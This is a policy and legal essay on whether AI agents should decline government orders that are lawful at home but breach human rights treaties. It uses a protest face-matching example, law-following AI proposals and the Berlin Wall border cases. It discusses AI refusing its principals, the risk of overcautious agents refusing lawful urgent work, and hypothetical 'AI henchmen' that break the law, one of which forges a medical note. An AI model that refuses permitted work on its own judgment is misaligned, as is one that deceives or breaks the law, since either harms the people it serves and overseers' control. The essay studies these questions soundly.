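# International human rights law as a limit on AI obedience to governments

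## The question and the legal instruments

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect the rights of people under their power. States created it to restrain governments, including the officials, soldiers and police officers who act for them. Governments now give some of these people's work to AI systems, and some of the orders they give will be legal under domestic law but violate international human rights law. One proposal is that AI systems should decline such orders, and judge them by international texts that most governments already claim to accept.

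In a hypothetical example, the face-matching order, an interior ministry runs an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with access to files, databases and other software. Acting under a valid statute, the ministry orders the agent to go through footage of a peaceful protest, match the faces to the national identity register, and return names and addresses. The ministry names no suspect and does not say why it wants the list.

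The question is whether an AI agent may obey a government order simply because local law permits it. If it may, its conduct will depend on the law wherever it runs, and a government that controls its legislature can authorize any order in advance by passing a law. Otherwise, someone has to supply another standard and defend the choice of it.

### Deference, ceiling, refusal

Deference to governments means carrying out an order because a public authority gave it and domestic law (the state's own constitution, statutes, decrees and court rulings) empowers that authority to give it. Most deference is unremarkable. A tax office that uses an AI agent to check returns needs the agent to apply the tax code as it stands, including parts a developer in another country might think unwise. An agent that questioned the merits of every statute would be of little use to a public administration and would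 put a company's opinions above those of an elected legislature.

Under the proposal, an AI system still defers to governments, but only up to a ceiling. Beyond that ceiling, it declines a government's order even if that government's law permits or requires the action. Refusing has different consequences in the two cases. If the statute merely allows the ministry to identify protesters, the ministry loses a convenient tool. If the statute also compels suppliers to assist, a refusal may break the law of the country where the company behind the agent does business.

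Refusal means openly declining to take part. If a ceiling covered the face-matching order, the agent would report that it will not do the matching. It would not return wrong names, quietly do the job badly, delete the footage or warn the protesters, because a ceiling only rules out compliance and does not license the agent to act against the state.

The same goes for correction. If the people responsible for the agent respond by shutting it down, retraining it or replacing it, the agent does not resist. Repeating the order more firmly is not correction, and the agent can decline again. But a ceiling defined in this way gives no defence against a ministry that has the technical means and the authority to alter the agent.

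Refusal may not protect the protesters, because the ministry can give the footage to clerks instead, and some readers will find it too weak for that reason. The case for stopping at refusal rests on what happens when the system is wrong. Suppose an agent mistakes a lawful search for a missing child for political surveillance. If it openly declines, the search is delayed and the ministry has a clear record of why. If it corrupts the results instead, nobody knows about the damage. The delay can also be serious, but people with more information can see the refusal and overrule it.

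### Who would apply the ceiling

Three actors could hold the line, and a proposal that makes sense for one of them can be a poor idea for another.

The state can decline to give the order. A parliament can repeal the statute, a court can set it aside, or a minister can withdraw the instruction. Human rights law was written with the state in mind, and the state is also the best-informed actor because it knows what the list is for. In the face-matching case, either the state has failed to apply the limit or it does not agree that the order exceeds it.

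A company that builds or sells the system makes different decisions, usually long before any protest. It chooses whether to sell to the ministry, which uses the contract prohibits, and whether the product can connect to an identity register. If it develops the model, it also writes the model specification, a published document on how its models should behave. The company may know a good deal about its customer but very little about the customer's latest requests to the system.

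The model receives the order during a task, with only the instruction, the footage, and whatever its training and context supply. That may not be enough to tell a protest from a football crowd, and the model cannot visit the square or question the minister. Any refusal results from choices the company made earlier, but the model must still judge, quickly and on thin evidence, whether this particular order exceeds the limit set by human rights law. Recommending that companies respect human rights is therefore a much smaller step than recommending that a model rule on each order as it arrives.

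### Four instruments

The oldest text that proposals draw on is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). Its thirty articles cover civil, political, economic and social rights. Article 12 protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, and Article 20 gives everyone the freedom of peaceful assembly. The Declaration addresses an unusually wide audience. The General Assembly proclaimed it as "a common standard of achievement for all peoples and all nations", to which "every individual and every organ of society" should strive to give effect. However, it is not a treaty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, in its entry *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, records a vote of forty-eight in favour, none against and eight abstentions, and explains that General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as international conventions do. Lawyers argue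 that parts of the Declaration have since become binding as custom, an argument that rests on the later practice of states and not on the 1948 vote.

Much of its civil and political content became treaty law in the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, in force since 23 March 1976. The ICCPR protects, among other things, life, liberty, fair trial, privacy, expression, assembly and the vote, and it prohibits torture and slavery. It binds the states that join it. Each "State Party" undertakes to respect and ensure the listed rights, to pass whatever laws that requires, and to provide an effective remedy even when the violator acted in an official capacity. *General comment no. 31 (80), The nature of the general legal obligation* (2004), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of eighteen experts that monitors the treaty, sets out how far these duties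 reach. Under the comment, they bind the state as a whole, so any branch or level of government, including an interior ministry, can put the state in breach. The duties do not bind private parties directly (they have no "direct horizontal effect"), but a state must also protect people against abuses by private persons and entities.

A government that shows its domestic law permits an act has met only part of what Articles 17 and 21 of the ICCPR require. Article 17 prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, and the word "arbitrary" would be redundant if a valid statute were always enough. Article 21 allows restrictions on peaceful assembly only if they conform to the law and are also "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a short list of purposes.

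UN bodies have commented on practices close to the face-matching order. The United Nations says in a Q&A on assemblies that people keep their right to privacy when they protest in public, and that facial recognition of a crowd might infringe it. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights recommended that states prohibit indiscriminate surveillance of peaceful assemblies and allow targeted measures only on reasonable suspicion of a crime or a specific threat to national security, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights*. In 2024 the Committee went further and recommended that the United Kingdom end police use of facial recognition at protests, according to the plain-English paraphrase in the Human Rights Tracker's *ICCPR concluding observations 2024, paragraph 53* (2024). A government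 may reject these recommendations, but they show that the bodies that interpret the treaty examine a practice even when national authorities have authorized it.

The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (1998) covers a far narrower range of wrongs. The treaty set up a permanent court at The Hague to try four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Crimes against humanity are listed acts, such as murder, torture or persecution, that form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The Court came into being when the treaty entered into force on 1 July 2002. The treaty binds the states that have joined it, but its criminal prohibitions, unlike the duties in the ICCPR, apply to individuals. Article 25 gives the Court jurisdiction over "natural persons", which excludes companies and software, and Article 27 removes any exemption for heads of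 state and officials. Article 33 allows a defence of government or superior orders only under strict conditions, and classes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

For companies, the main text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Its thirty-one principles come in three parts: the duty of states to protect people against abuse by businesses, the responsibility of businesses to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people whom businesses have harmed. The principles apply to all states and to all businesses, whatever their size, sector or ownership, so they cover AI developers. The Human Rights Council, which is made up of governments and is separate from the expert Committee, endorsed them on 16 June 2011. They are not binding, and their opening pages rule out reading them as a source of new obligations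 in international law, but they set a demanding expectation. Under the commentary to Principle 11, a company's responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", whether or not the state meets its own duties. Principle 12 defines that responsibility by reference to the Universal Declaration, the ICCPR, its sister covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and core labour standards, so rights that states wrote down as their own obligations become a benchmark for private companies. Principle 23 addresses companies that face conflicting requirements.

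### Texts that people choose to build in

None of the four texts is addressed to AI systems. The ICCPR binds states, the Rome Statute punishes human beings, and the Guiding Principles concern states and enterprises. The Declaration's phrase "every organ of society" comes closest, but in 1948 it meant institutions made up of people. Newer law has not changed this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes a 2024 Council of Europe convention as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but that too is an agreement between states about what they will do.

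Strictly speaking, then, an AI agent cannot violate the ICCPR, though a state can violate it by using an agent. A developer can still treat the text as a specification and train a model to behave as though the text applied to it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe this method for law in general, in which designers have a system follow the rules that would apply if it were a human actor, whether or not those rules apply to the system itself. Law-following AI, the design of agents that refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, is a related approach. Legislators have begun to draw similar comparisons with human actors. Kolt and colleagues note that recent statutes in California and New York refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

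Each text loses something when it is converted into a limit on a model's obedience. The ICCPR requires states to pass laws and provide remedies, which a model cannot do. Mostly its duties to refrain carry over, such as the duty not to interfere with someone's privacy, and these suit a limit that can only make a model refuse. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and Kolt and colleagues doubt that such human-centred concepts fit AI systems. A developer would probably have to ask what the ministry intends and what the agent's work would contribute to it, and leave aside the agent's own state of mind.

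Someone also has to make the choices that a legal system normally makes through its institutions. Kolt and colleagues list several, such as which bodies of law to include, how to interpret them, and how much assurance of compliance to demand. At present, developers typically write the specifications themselves, with little public input. A company that builds the ICCPR into its model uses a text that governments negotiated, but the company still decides whether to use it and how the model should interpret "arbitrary".

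Critics make three objections to using human rights law in this way. They say it is unenforceable, because a government that wants the names can replace the system or punish the company, and no international police force will stop it. They say it is vague, because terms such as "arbitrary" and "necessary" could be used to justify either obeying or refusing the face-matching order. And they say it is culturally biased, because the norms reflect the values of some societies, chiefly Western ones, and a company that builds them in imposes those values on everybody else.

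## Proposals to limit obedience by human rights law instead of domestic law

The main alternative to a human rights limit is to hold AI agents to domestic law alone. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) compares two designs for a highly capable agent whose principal, the person or body that instructs it, wants something illegal. An "AI henchman" treats the law as a list of risks to its principal and breaks it whenever the gain outweighs the risk. It may still scrupulously obey minor laws, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. A law-following agent is also loyal, but it refuses illegal actions even if nobody would find out.

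The rule comes from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. An employee has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and is still liable for a wrong committed on an employer's orders. *Law-Following AI* applies this rule to AI agents but does not require them to obey every law perfectly. It gives most weight to criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and sometimes allows agents to act when the law is uncertain.

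The case is strongest for government work. Human officials who abuse their power risk prosecution or a lawsuit, but fear of these consequences does not deter software, and the victim may have nobody to sue. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent that runs a state prison forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and his eyesight never recovers. The agent is not a legal person, the state is immune, and the medical staff believed the note. The paper therefore proposes that governments show that an agent follows the law before they give it a sensitive post.

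This would stop an agent from carrying out an unlawful order, but the face-matching order rests on a valid statute. A law-following agent would check whether the statute conflicts with the constitution or case law, and if it found no conflict, it would match the faces. The ICCPR would change its decision only in a country that has made the treaty part of its own law.

### Why the law, and whose law

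Developers could instead choose their agents' ethical limits themselves. *Law-Following AI* illustrates the problem with this approach using an episode from early 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator produced racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that Google's employees had built in their own politics. Whether or not the critics were right, AI developers are a very small and unrepresentative group.

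The paper argues that law is more legitimate than ethics because a whole society takes part in making it. In a republic, it holds, law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". In the United States, a bill must pass legislative bodies with different electorates, and courts can strike down the resulting law. Law is also more practical than ethics because people broadly agree on where to find it and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

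The argument depends heavily on the words "in a republic", and other advocates include the same condition. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, claims superior legitimacy for law "in democratic countries, at least", and Kolt and colleagues base that legitimacy on lawmaking that is open and accountable to the public. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, restates the claim for "democratically enacted laws". If a ruler appoints the legislature and dismisses judges who displease him, these arguments give an AI agent no reason to prefer his statutes to anything else.

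*Law-Following AI* acknowledges that an agent that rigorously follows an autocracy's laws could block acts of resistance, or watch dissidents and report them because a statute requires it. The paper calls this "rule by law", in which a government uses law as a tool without accepting it as a restraint. It leaves the problem as an open research question.

Part of the case for law-following AI still holds under an autocracy. The law is still easier to look up than the developer's moral views, and a law-following agent would still stop a provincial police chief from exceeding his powers. A prisoner whose warden is breaking the regime's own rules would be better off with such an agent than with one that obeys the warden regardless of the law. But the ruler can remove these benefits by changing the law by decree.

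Automation may also make a bad law worse. O'Keefe and colleagues compare automated compliance to perfect enforcement, under which a rule that officials seldom applied suddenly applies to everyone. Officials often enforce a repressive law unevenly, because some are lazy and others are sympathetic. *Law-Following AI* counts an imperfectly loyal human workforce as a safeguard against tyranny and warns that AI henchmen would remove it, but agents that faithfully apply a dictator's decrees would remove it too.

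The problem also arises outside dictatorships. Boeglin observes that some countries embrace discrimination by race, religion or sex, and he is concerned that AI might absorb those values. But he also sees an advantage in fitting AI systems to local law, because it avoids imposing one framework on every country. Limiting obedience by human rights law would impose a shared framework to some extent, but local legislatures could not remove the limit.

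### Human rights as common ground

The philosopher Iason Gabriel made an early case for looking beyond domestic standards while working at DeepMind, an AI laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from the premise that reasonable people disagree about morality and will continue to do so. Even if some people found the true moral theory, Gabriel argues, they could not persuade everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who remained unpersuaded. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. One method he examines is John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies agree on principles for one limited subject, each for their own reasons.

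Gabriel thinks that looking for such agreement within each society works up to a point. But societies differ a great deal in their ideas of justice, and some accept practices that are oppressive or dangerous to life. Governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and he would allow constraints on the technology even against practices that most people in a society support. He adds that decent groups with different moral outlooks often come into conflict, so harmless local standards can still clash across borders. Advanced AI may also be hard to divide into national versions, much as the internet has kept its basic design despite governments' attempts to localize it.

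Kolt and colleagues show that it could be hard to determine which country's law applies to an AI system. The answer might depend on where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people it affects live. If a foreign company built an agent that runs on servers in a third country, several countries' laws could apply. A shared international standard would not settle every such question, but it would matter less which country's law applied.

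Gabriel considers human rights the leading candidate for a global consensus. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have proved useful in reducing harm. He points to justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He proposes that AI designers make their systems compatible with human rights doctrine. His proposal does not include a procedure for refusing government orders, though his argument against leaving everything to local rulers applies to such orders.

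Gabriel notes that negative rights, which forbid harm, have wide support but give little guidance on what a system should do, while positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have less support. He also discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation, and concludes that talk of consensus in AI alignment may be premature. His conclusion concerns AI codes, not human rights treaties, but his condition that people must continue to endorse a principle after seeing it in practice applies to both. Nearly every government will endorse a right to privacy in a declaration, but fewer may still endorse it after an AI agent cites it to refuse a request from their interior ministry.

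### Negative rights as safety constraints

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, try to turn Gabriel's suggestion into an engineering proposal. They restrict it to negative rights, such as the rights not to be killed or tortured, because every AI system can refrain from violating these, whereas requiring every system to provide pensions would make little sense. An international convention would list the rights, and an AI system would pursue its goals only within the limits they set.

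Words like "liberty" are too abstract for a machine to apply directly, so Bajgar and Horenovsky define a behaviour as compliant with human rights if a particular adjudication system, such as a court, would rule that it is. The adjudicator usually identifies the relevant rights, then asks whether the conduct interferes with them and, if so, whether the interference is justified. An AI system would learn to predict these rulings and discard plans likely to be judged in violation of human rights. It could train on human feedback, legislation and past cases, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

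The system must also act on the prediction. Suppose it scores each plan as *R* − *P*, where *R* is the reward for doing its assigned task and *P* is the expected penalty for violating rights. If *R* can grow without limit, a large enough reward will outweigh any penalty. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest capping the reward. If *R* can never exceed some value *B*, then every plan with a penalty above *B* scores less than zero, and the system does better by doing nothing, which scores zero. The cap therefore sets the greatest risk to rights that the system will accept. They also want the system to train on the combined score, because otherwise it may search for the nearest plan that evades the rights check.

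Their rule for conflicts comes close to open refusal. When a statute seems to conflict with negative human rights, the system should ask humans for advice or refrain from acting. If the agent asks the official who issued the face-matching order, it will probably get the same order back, so it would have to consult a court, a regulator or someone else outside the ministry's chain of command.

The design fits government orders poorly as it stands, for three reasons. First, Bajgar and Horenovsky confine it to civilian uses and exclude "military and other security deployments", which may well include an interior ministry's use of AI to identify protesters. Second, they accept that public interests can sometimes override a right and want a legitimate public authority to decide when, but the ministry will claim to be such an authority. Third, they expect even authoritarian governments to join because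 no government wants dangerous AI "autonomously violating human rights in their streets". A government might plausibly fear AI that nobody controls, but one that wants to identify its opponents has no such reason to fear AI that follows its orders. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede that consensus may be incomplete on rights that protect citizens from their own state.

### Treaties that states choose for their agents

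*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) adapts law-following AI to the international level. It proposes agents that work for states and generally follow instructions, but decline actions that would breach a treaty the state has chosen. The main aim is to help governments make credible promises to each other about advanced AI. Checking that a rival is keeping its promises can require inspections that expose its secrets, and agents that reliably refuse to break the treaty could reduce the need for those inspections.

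Maas and Olasunkanmi would leave responsibility with people and institutions. They would attribute the agent's conduct to the state that deploys it, and the agent would not become a legal actor with duties of its own. The agent could interpret treaties using the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or states could write special rules of interpretation and create a body to settle disputes.

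Maas and Olasunkanmi concentrate on new treaties about AI, and mention human rights treaties as a possible extension whose details they leave for later work. If a state designated the ICCPR as a treaty its AI agents must follow, a ministry's agent might decline the face-matching order. The government would have little basis to complain of foreign interference, since it would have chosen the limit itself. A limit chosen this way is the most legitimate kind but also the easiest to avoid, because the governments most likely to give abusive orders have the least reason to adopt it. It could still be useful to a government that wants to restrain its successors, provided the next minister cannot simply change the agent's settings.

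Many states have already made a related commitment by supporting a political declaration that military uses of AI in armed conflict must comply with their obligations under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. O'Keefe and colleagues, who cite the declaration, also explain that such rules are difficult to build into a machine, because an over-cautious weapon could refuse to engage a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it. A human rights limit on the obedience of civilian AI agents carries a similar risk, since an over-cautious agent could refuse to help with a lawful and urgent police search.

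Kolt and colleagues include international law among the bodies of law that a developer could select, but list the use of human rights concepts as an unresolved difficulty in their field. They also describe legal compliance as a minimum to which developers can add other safeguards. Kolt's co-authors include O'Keefe, Boeglin and Gabriel, so the supporters of domestic law and the supporters of human rights overlap.

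An agent could apply both standards by declining any order that breaches either domestic law or human rights law. The two would conflict only where domestic law requires something that human rights law forbids.

### The argument over "all lawful use"

Companies that sell AI to governments face the same question. After a public dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), who advise companies on technology and human rights, argued in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* against requiring AI suppliers to permit any use that the law allows. They report that the US General Services Administration's draft rules for civilian contracts would also give the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under such a clause, the company that supplied the face-matching agent could not object as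 long as the statute stood.

They take the case for the clause seriously. Governments have legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public, so it may seem right that public law, rather than investors or billionaire founders, should decide how officials use a product. They respond first that national laws can fall short of human rights standards. Their US examples are the absence of a federal privacy law and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect large amounts of Americans' data while monitoring foreigners abroad without a warrant. They argue this conflict only briefly, and a reader who thinks Section 702 is compatible with the ICCPR will want a closer analysis.

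They also argue that governments may signal that they do not intend to follow their own laws. This is a good reason to distrust a contract that relies on the customer's promise to act lawfully, but a weaker reason to prefer human rights law to domestic law, since an agent that follows domestic law would also refuse illegal orders. Finally, they argue that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in Washington sets a precedent that will make it harder to resist the same demand from a government whose laws are much worse.

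Instead of the clause, Allison-Hope and Levine want companies to apply international human rights law and the UN Guiding Principles, which already set out what businesses should do when requirements conflict. They regard this standard as more stable than a company's own notions of ethics, safety or democratic values. The company would check for foreseeable harm throughout design and deployment, and use its findings to decide how to train the model, what the product can do and whether to sell it. The decisions about training and product capabilities connect the proposal to model behaviour, though Allison-Hope and Levine leave open how a model should judge an individual order.

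### A private company picks the law

All these proposals, except the one that leaves the choice to states, face a serious democratic objection. Suppose an elected legislature passes the protest statute after a public debate and an independent court upholds it. The ministry then buys an agent, which declines the work because its developer, a private company in another country that no voter chose, has decided that a treaty outranks the statute. A judge who sets a law aside hears both sides, gives reasons and usually answers to a higher court, but the company may have only edited a document.

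This problem is worse if hundreds of public offices use the same model, because one editorial decision by its developer changes how all of them apply the law. *Law-Following AI* raises the concern that a single district judge could have similar power over law-following agents, and suggests giving such disputes to a randomly selected panel of judges, a safeguard that would not apply to a developer's decisions.

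The refusals would also affect government bodies unevenly. A national ministry with its own engineers could run a model that has no such limit, while a town council would have to accept whatever the commercial product does. One office might then apply a statute fully while another could hardly apply it at all. This would damage the equal application of law, which human rights law is itself supposed to protect.

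Boeglin states the principle behind this objection, although he is answering critics of law-following AI in general. He argues that a flawed law should be reformed for everyone, and he sees no reason for AI to follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. A clerk who refuses to match the faces may lose his job, and it is hard to explain to him why a software product should have more freedom to refuse than he does.

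It is also unclear where the selection of rights would end. Bajgar and Horenovsky say property would almost certainly be on their list. An AI agent might then decline to process a land reform that voters had supported for decades, and its developer could sincerely cite human rights as the reason.

Some of this also applies to law-following AI. *Law-Following AI* treats the ban on murder as far more important than the ban on jaywalking, and leaves open which laws an agent must follow and how strictly. Boeglin would have agents focus on laws that carry meaningful sanctions and that authorities regularly enforce. Someone must make these choices too, and at present it is likely to be the developer. But a developer of law-following AI chooses among laws that a state has enacted, whereas a company that applies a treaty against a statute overrules the state's latest decision.

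Boeglin's objection about equal rules is much stronger against a limit based on the whole ICCPR than against one based on the gravest crimes. An agent that refuses to help with a crime against humanity follows a rule that already binds human clerks. But the ICCPR's duties fall on the state, so an agent that cites Article 17 to refuse an order claims a freedom that a clerk may not have.

Another reply is that a model that declines to help carry out a law does not strike it down. The statute remains in force, and the ministry can use its own staff or another supplier. This reply is good while those alternatives exist, but it becomes less convincing as administrations lose the staff who did this work and come to depend on two or three models, because a refusal by all of them would then have much the same effect as repeal.

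A company can also reduce its own discretion by publishing the treaty text it uses before any order arrives and by following the interpretations of bodies it does not control. One example is the UN Human Rights Committee's recommendation against police facial recognition at protests. Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition of compliance similarly refers every question to an adjudicator. But no international tribunal hears appeals from a model's refusals, so the company would have to predict how one would rule, and the ministry would have nowhere to challenge that prediction.

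One possible compromise would be to defer to domestic law where elections are free and courts are independent, and to apply the treaty elsewhere. This follows the argument from democratic legitimacy, but it would require a company to grade governments, which is more openly political than reading a treaty, and to update the grades as governments change. A uniform limit avoids the grading but will sometimes override a decision that a democracy made fairly. Such a limit is easier to defend when it covers only very grave wrongs.

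### What a developer writes down

Developers already make such choices in their published specifications, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Kolt and colleagues complain that the choice of principles for these documents is often opaque. *Law-Following AI* reports that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. A developer that wanted human rights law to limit obedience would have to write that limit into its specification, and small differences in wording could determine whether the AI obeys the face-matching order.

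If the specification only requires a model to obey applicable law, the model carries out the order, because the statute is valid. The result is harder to predict if the specification lists forbidden acts instead. A ban on helping with persecution would not clearly cover the order, since the ministry has not said why it wants the names. A ban on mass surveillance fits better, because the ministry suspects nobody in particular and wants to compare a whole crowd with the whole population. But the ministry could reply that monitoring one protest on one afternoon is not "mass" surveillance, and the model would need a definition of the term to answer.

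A specification could instead refer to legitimate authority, which depends on how the government acquired the power and who can check its use. The statute would count in the ministry's favour, but the ministry's failure to state a purpose would count against it. A sensible model would probably ask what the list is for and whether a court has approved it. A general commitment to human rights would require the model to apply Articles 17 and 21 of the ICCPR and decide whether the interference is arbitrary and whether it is necessary. This approach would give the protesters the most protection in principle, but it would also require the most judgement from the model.

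*Law-Following AI* suggests that legislators could require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. The same duty could cover treaties. A company would have to name the treaty, say whose interpretation it uses, and publish test results showing how often its models wrongly refuse or wrongly obey orders. Before signing a contract, a ministry could then learn what the agent would refuse to do, and the legislature could object while other suppliers were still available.

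## When obeying domestic law was no defence: soldiers and border guards

Boeglin objected that AI should not follow different rules from those people impose on themselves. For a small class of orders, a limit that their own government cannot remove already applies to people. Courts have convicted ministers, soldiers and police officers for killings that their superiors ordered and that the defendants believed, or claimed to believe, were legal.

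On the same day in 2001, the European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about the border between East and West Germany. *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* concerned three leaders of the communist East German state, the German Democratic Republic (GDR), and *K.-H. W. v. Germany* concerned a border guard.

### Law and orders at the East German border

About two and a half million people left the GDR for the West between 1949 and 1961. The GDR government then built the Berlin Wall and lined the border with mines and automatic firing devices. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, and another group counted 938.

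The GDR's written rules on shooting were moderate. Its statutes allowed guards to use firearms to prevent a serious crime or to arrest someone strongly suspected of one. Guards had to give a warning in most cases, preserve life where possible and give first aid. Leaving the country without permission was an offence, but it counted as serious only in certain circumstances, such as when the person used a weapon. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later accepted that the wording on firearms corresponded to that of West German law.

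The guards had much harsher orders. They were to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them, and to protect the border at all costs. Guards on duty when someone got across could expect an investigation by the military prosecutor, while those who killed someone trying to cross could expect congratulations. Some received medals, leave or a bonus for it.

After reunification, German courts convicted Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz of intentional homicide for their part in this system and gave them prison sentences of five and a half to seven and a half years. The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that their acts had not been crimes in the GDR. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence under national or international law when they did it.

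The judges rejected the complaint, mainly on the basis of the GDR's own law. The victims were unarmed, and some had brought only a ladder, so they had committed no serious crime and the statutes did not permit the shootings. Article 95 of the GDR's criminal code also barred anyone who violated human rights from citing "statute law, an order or written instructions" as a justification, though the GDR ignored this rule.

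The ICCPR supported the convictions, though the courts convicted the men of homicide, not of violating the treaty. The GDR ratified the ICCPR in 1974 but never made it part of domestic law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that this did not change the state's international obligations, and that a correct reading of the border statute had to respect them. The treaty also made it harder for the leaders to claim surprise. In 1984 a British member of the UN Human Rights Committee said that killing someone for trying to cross a frontier was a summary execution.

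These judgments are therefore a weaker precedent for the proposed ceiling than they first appear. They show that official orders and practice do not excuse a killing that the written law forbids, but they do not settle what should happen when the statute itself requires the wrongful act.

### Statutes too unjust to apply

The German courts took their answer to that problem from Gustav Radbruch, a law professor who wrote about it after the crimes of the Nazis. Under his formula, enacted law normally prevails even when it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is. It gives way only when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. In a 1996 ruling that the European Court of Human Rights quotes at length, the Federal Constitutional Court stressed that this rarely happens, and that a statute any enlightened person would reject can still be valid law.

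"Intolerable" is a vague word, and the Federal Court of Justice acknowledged that the formula was hard to apply. It therefore used the international human rights covenants as a more specific guide to whether a state had violated rights recognized by the world's legal community. The proposal for AI would use the ICCPR in a similar way, replacing a developer's sense of injustice with a published text. But the German judges did not treat every breach of the covenant as enough to rule out obedience to domestic law as a defence. They were dealing with the intentional killing of unarmed people who wanted to leave.

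The Constitutional Court also had to explain why Germany's absolute ban on retroactive punishment did not protect the defendants. It reasoned that the ban protects people's trust in criminal statutes that respect fundamental rights and were passed by a democratic legislature. The GDR's practice of killing people at its border did not merit that trust. Supporters of law-following AI rely on a similar condition when they base the law's legitimacy on democratic lawmaking.

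The European judges did not adopt Radbruch's formula. The German courts had given different reasons for refusing the defence, and the European judges said it was enough that the result complied with Article 7.

### What the border guard could have known

K.-H. W. had volunteered for three years' service at the urging of his father, a career officer. One night in February 1972, when he was 20, he and another guard saw Manfred Weylandt swimming away from East Berlin. They shouted, fired warning shots and then kept firing. A bullet hit Weylandt in the head and he drowned. The guards received a decoration and a bonus of 150 marks, and officials told Weylandt's widow that he had killed himself. In 1993 a Berlin court gave K.-H. W. a suspended sentence of one year and ten months.

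The European Court of Human Rights accepted that his case was harder than the leaders'. He had not designed the system, he had gone through political indoctrination, and he risked an investigation if the swimmer escaped. The judges still upheld the conviction by fourteen votes to three. They noted that anyone could read the constitution and the criminal code, and that he had volunteered knowing he might have to shoot at fugitives. They held that even a private soldier could not show "total, blind obedience" to orders that flagrantly violated both the GDR's own legal principles and the right to life. The GDR had not yet ratified the ICCPR when he fired, but the judges thought any ordinary citizen should have known that shooting unarmed people for trying to leave violated human rights.

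Judge Cabral Barreto disagreed, arguing that the court should ask what a normal person in the same place at the same time could have foreseen. The criminal code prohibited killing, but the authorities required guards to fire. No court had ruled on the conflict, and an East German lawyer would presumably have advised the guard to obey. The only trouble the guard could foresee was an inquiry if he let the man go. Cabral Barreto added that the fifteen-year time limit for prosecuting the killing had expired in 1987.

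Pellonpää (2001), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Pellonpää, Joined by Judge Zupančič*, voted against the three leaders but thought the same reasoning helped the guard. He reasoned that the leaders could not defend themselves by invoking a system they had created, whereas the guard was to some extent its victim. The German courts had in effect told the guard that he should have detached himself from his surroundings and followed the parts of GDR law that resembled the law of a free country.

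This is a strong argument against punishing a frightened 20-year-old, but it matters much less for AI. The dissenters objected to convicting a man under an interpretation he could not have expected. A refusal rule that a developer writes before selling a system surprises nobody, and nobody proposes to imprison the model. None of the dissenters thought the guard ought to have fired, and Pellonpää wrote that he would have deserved "all admiration" if he had refused.

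### Plainly unlawful orders

The judges in the border cases could draw on an older rule about superior orders. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, following orders did not free defendants from responsibility, though it could reduce their sentences. In 1950 the UN's International Law Commission restated the rule as Nuremberg Principle IV. A person who acts on the orders of a government or a superior remains responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

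Israel's courts developed a test for which orders a soldier must recognize as unlawful. In October 1956, Israeli border police enforcing a curfew on the Arab village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty people. The authorities had brought the curfew forward while many villagers were away at work, and most of those killed were on their way home. The police argued that they had followed orders. In 1958 a military court held that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying over it like a black flag. The illegality must be obvious to anyone with eyes and a conscience, so a technical defect that only a lawyer would notice is not enough. The court convicted eight men, all of whom were free by 1960.

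Article 33 of the Rome Statute sets the current rule for the International Criminal Court. Obeying an order from a military or civilian superior excuses a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so a defendant accused of those crimes cannot argue that the illegality was hard to see.

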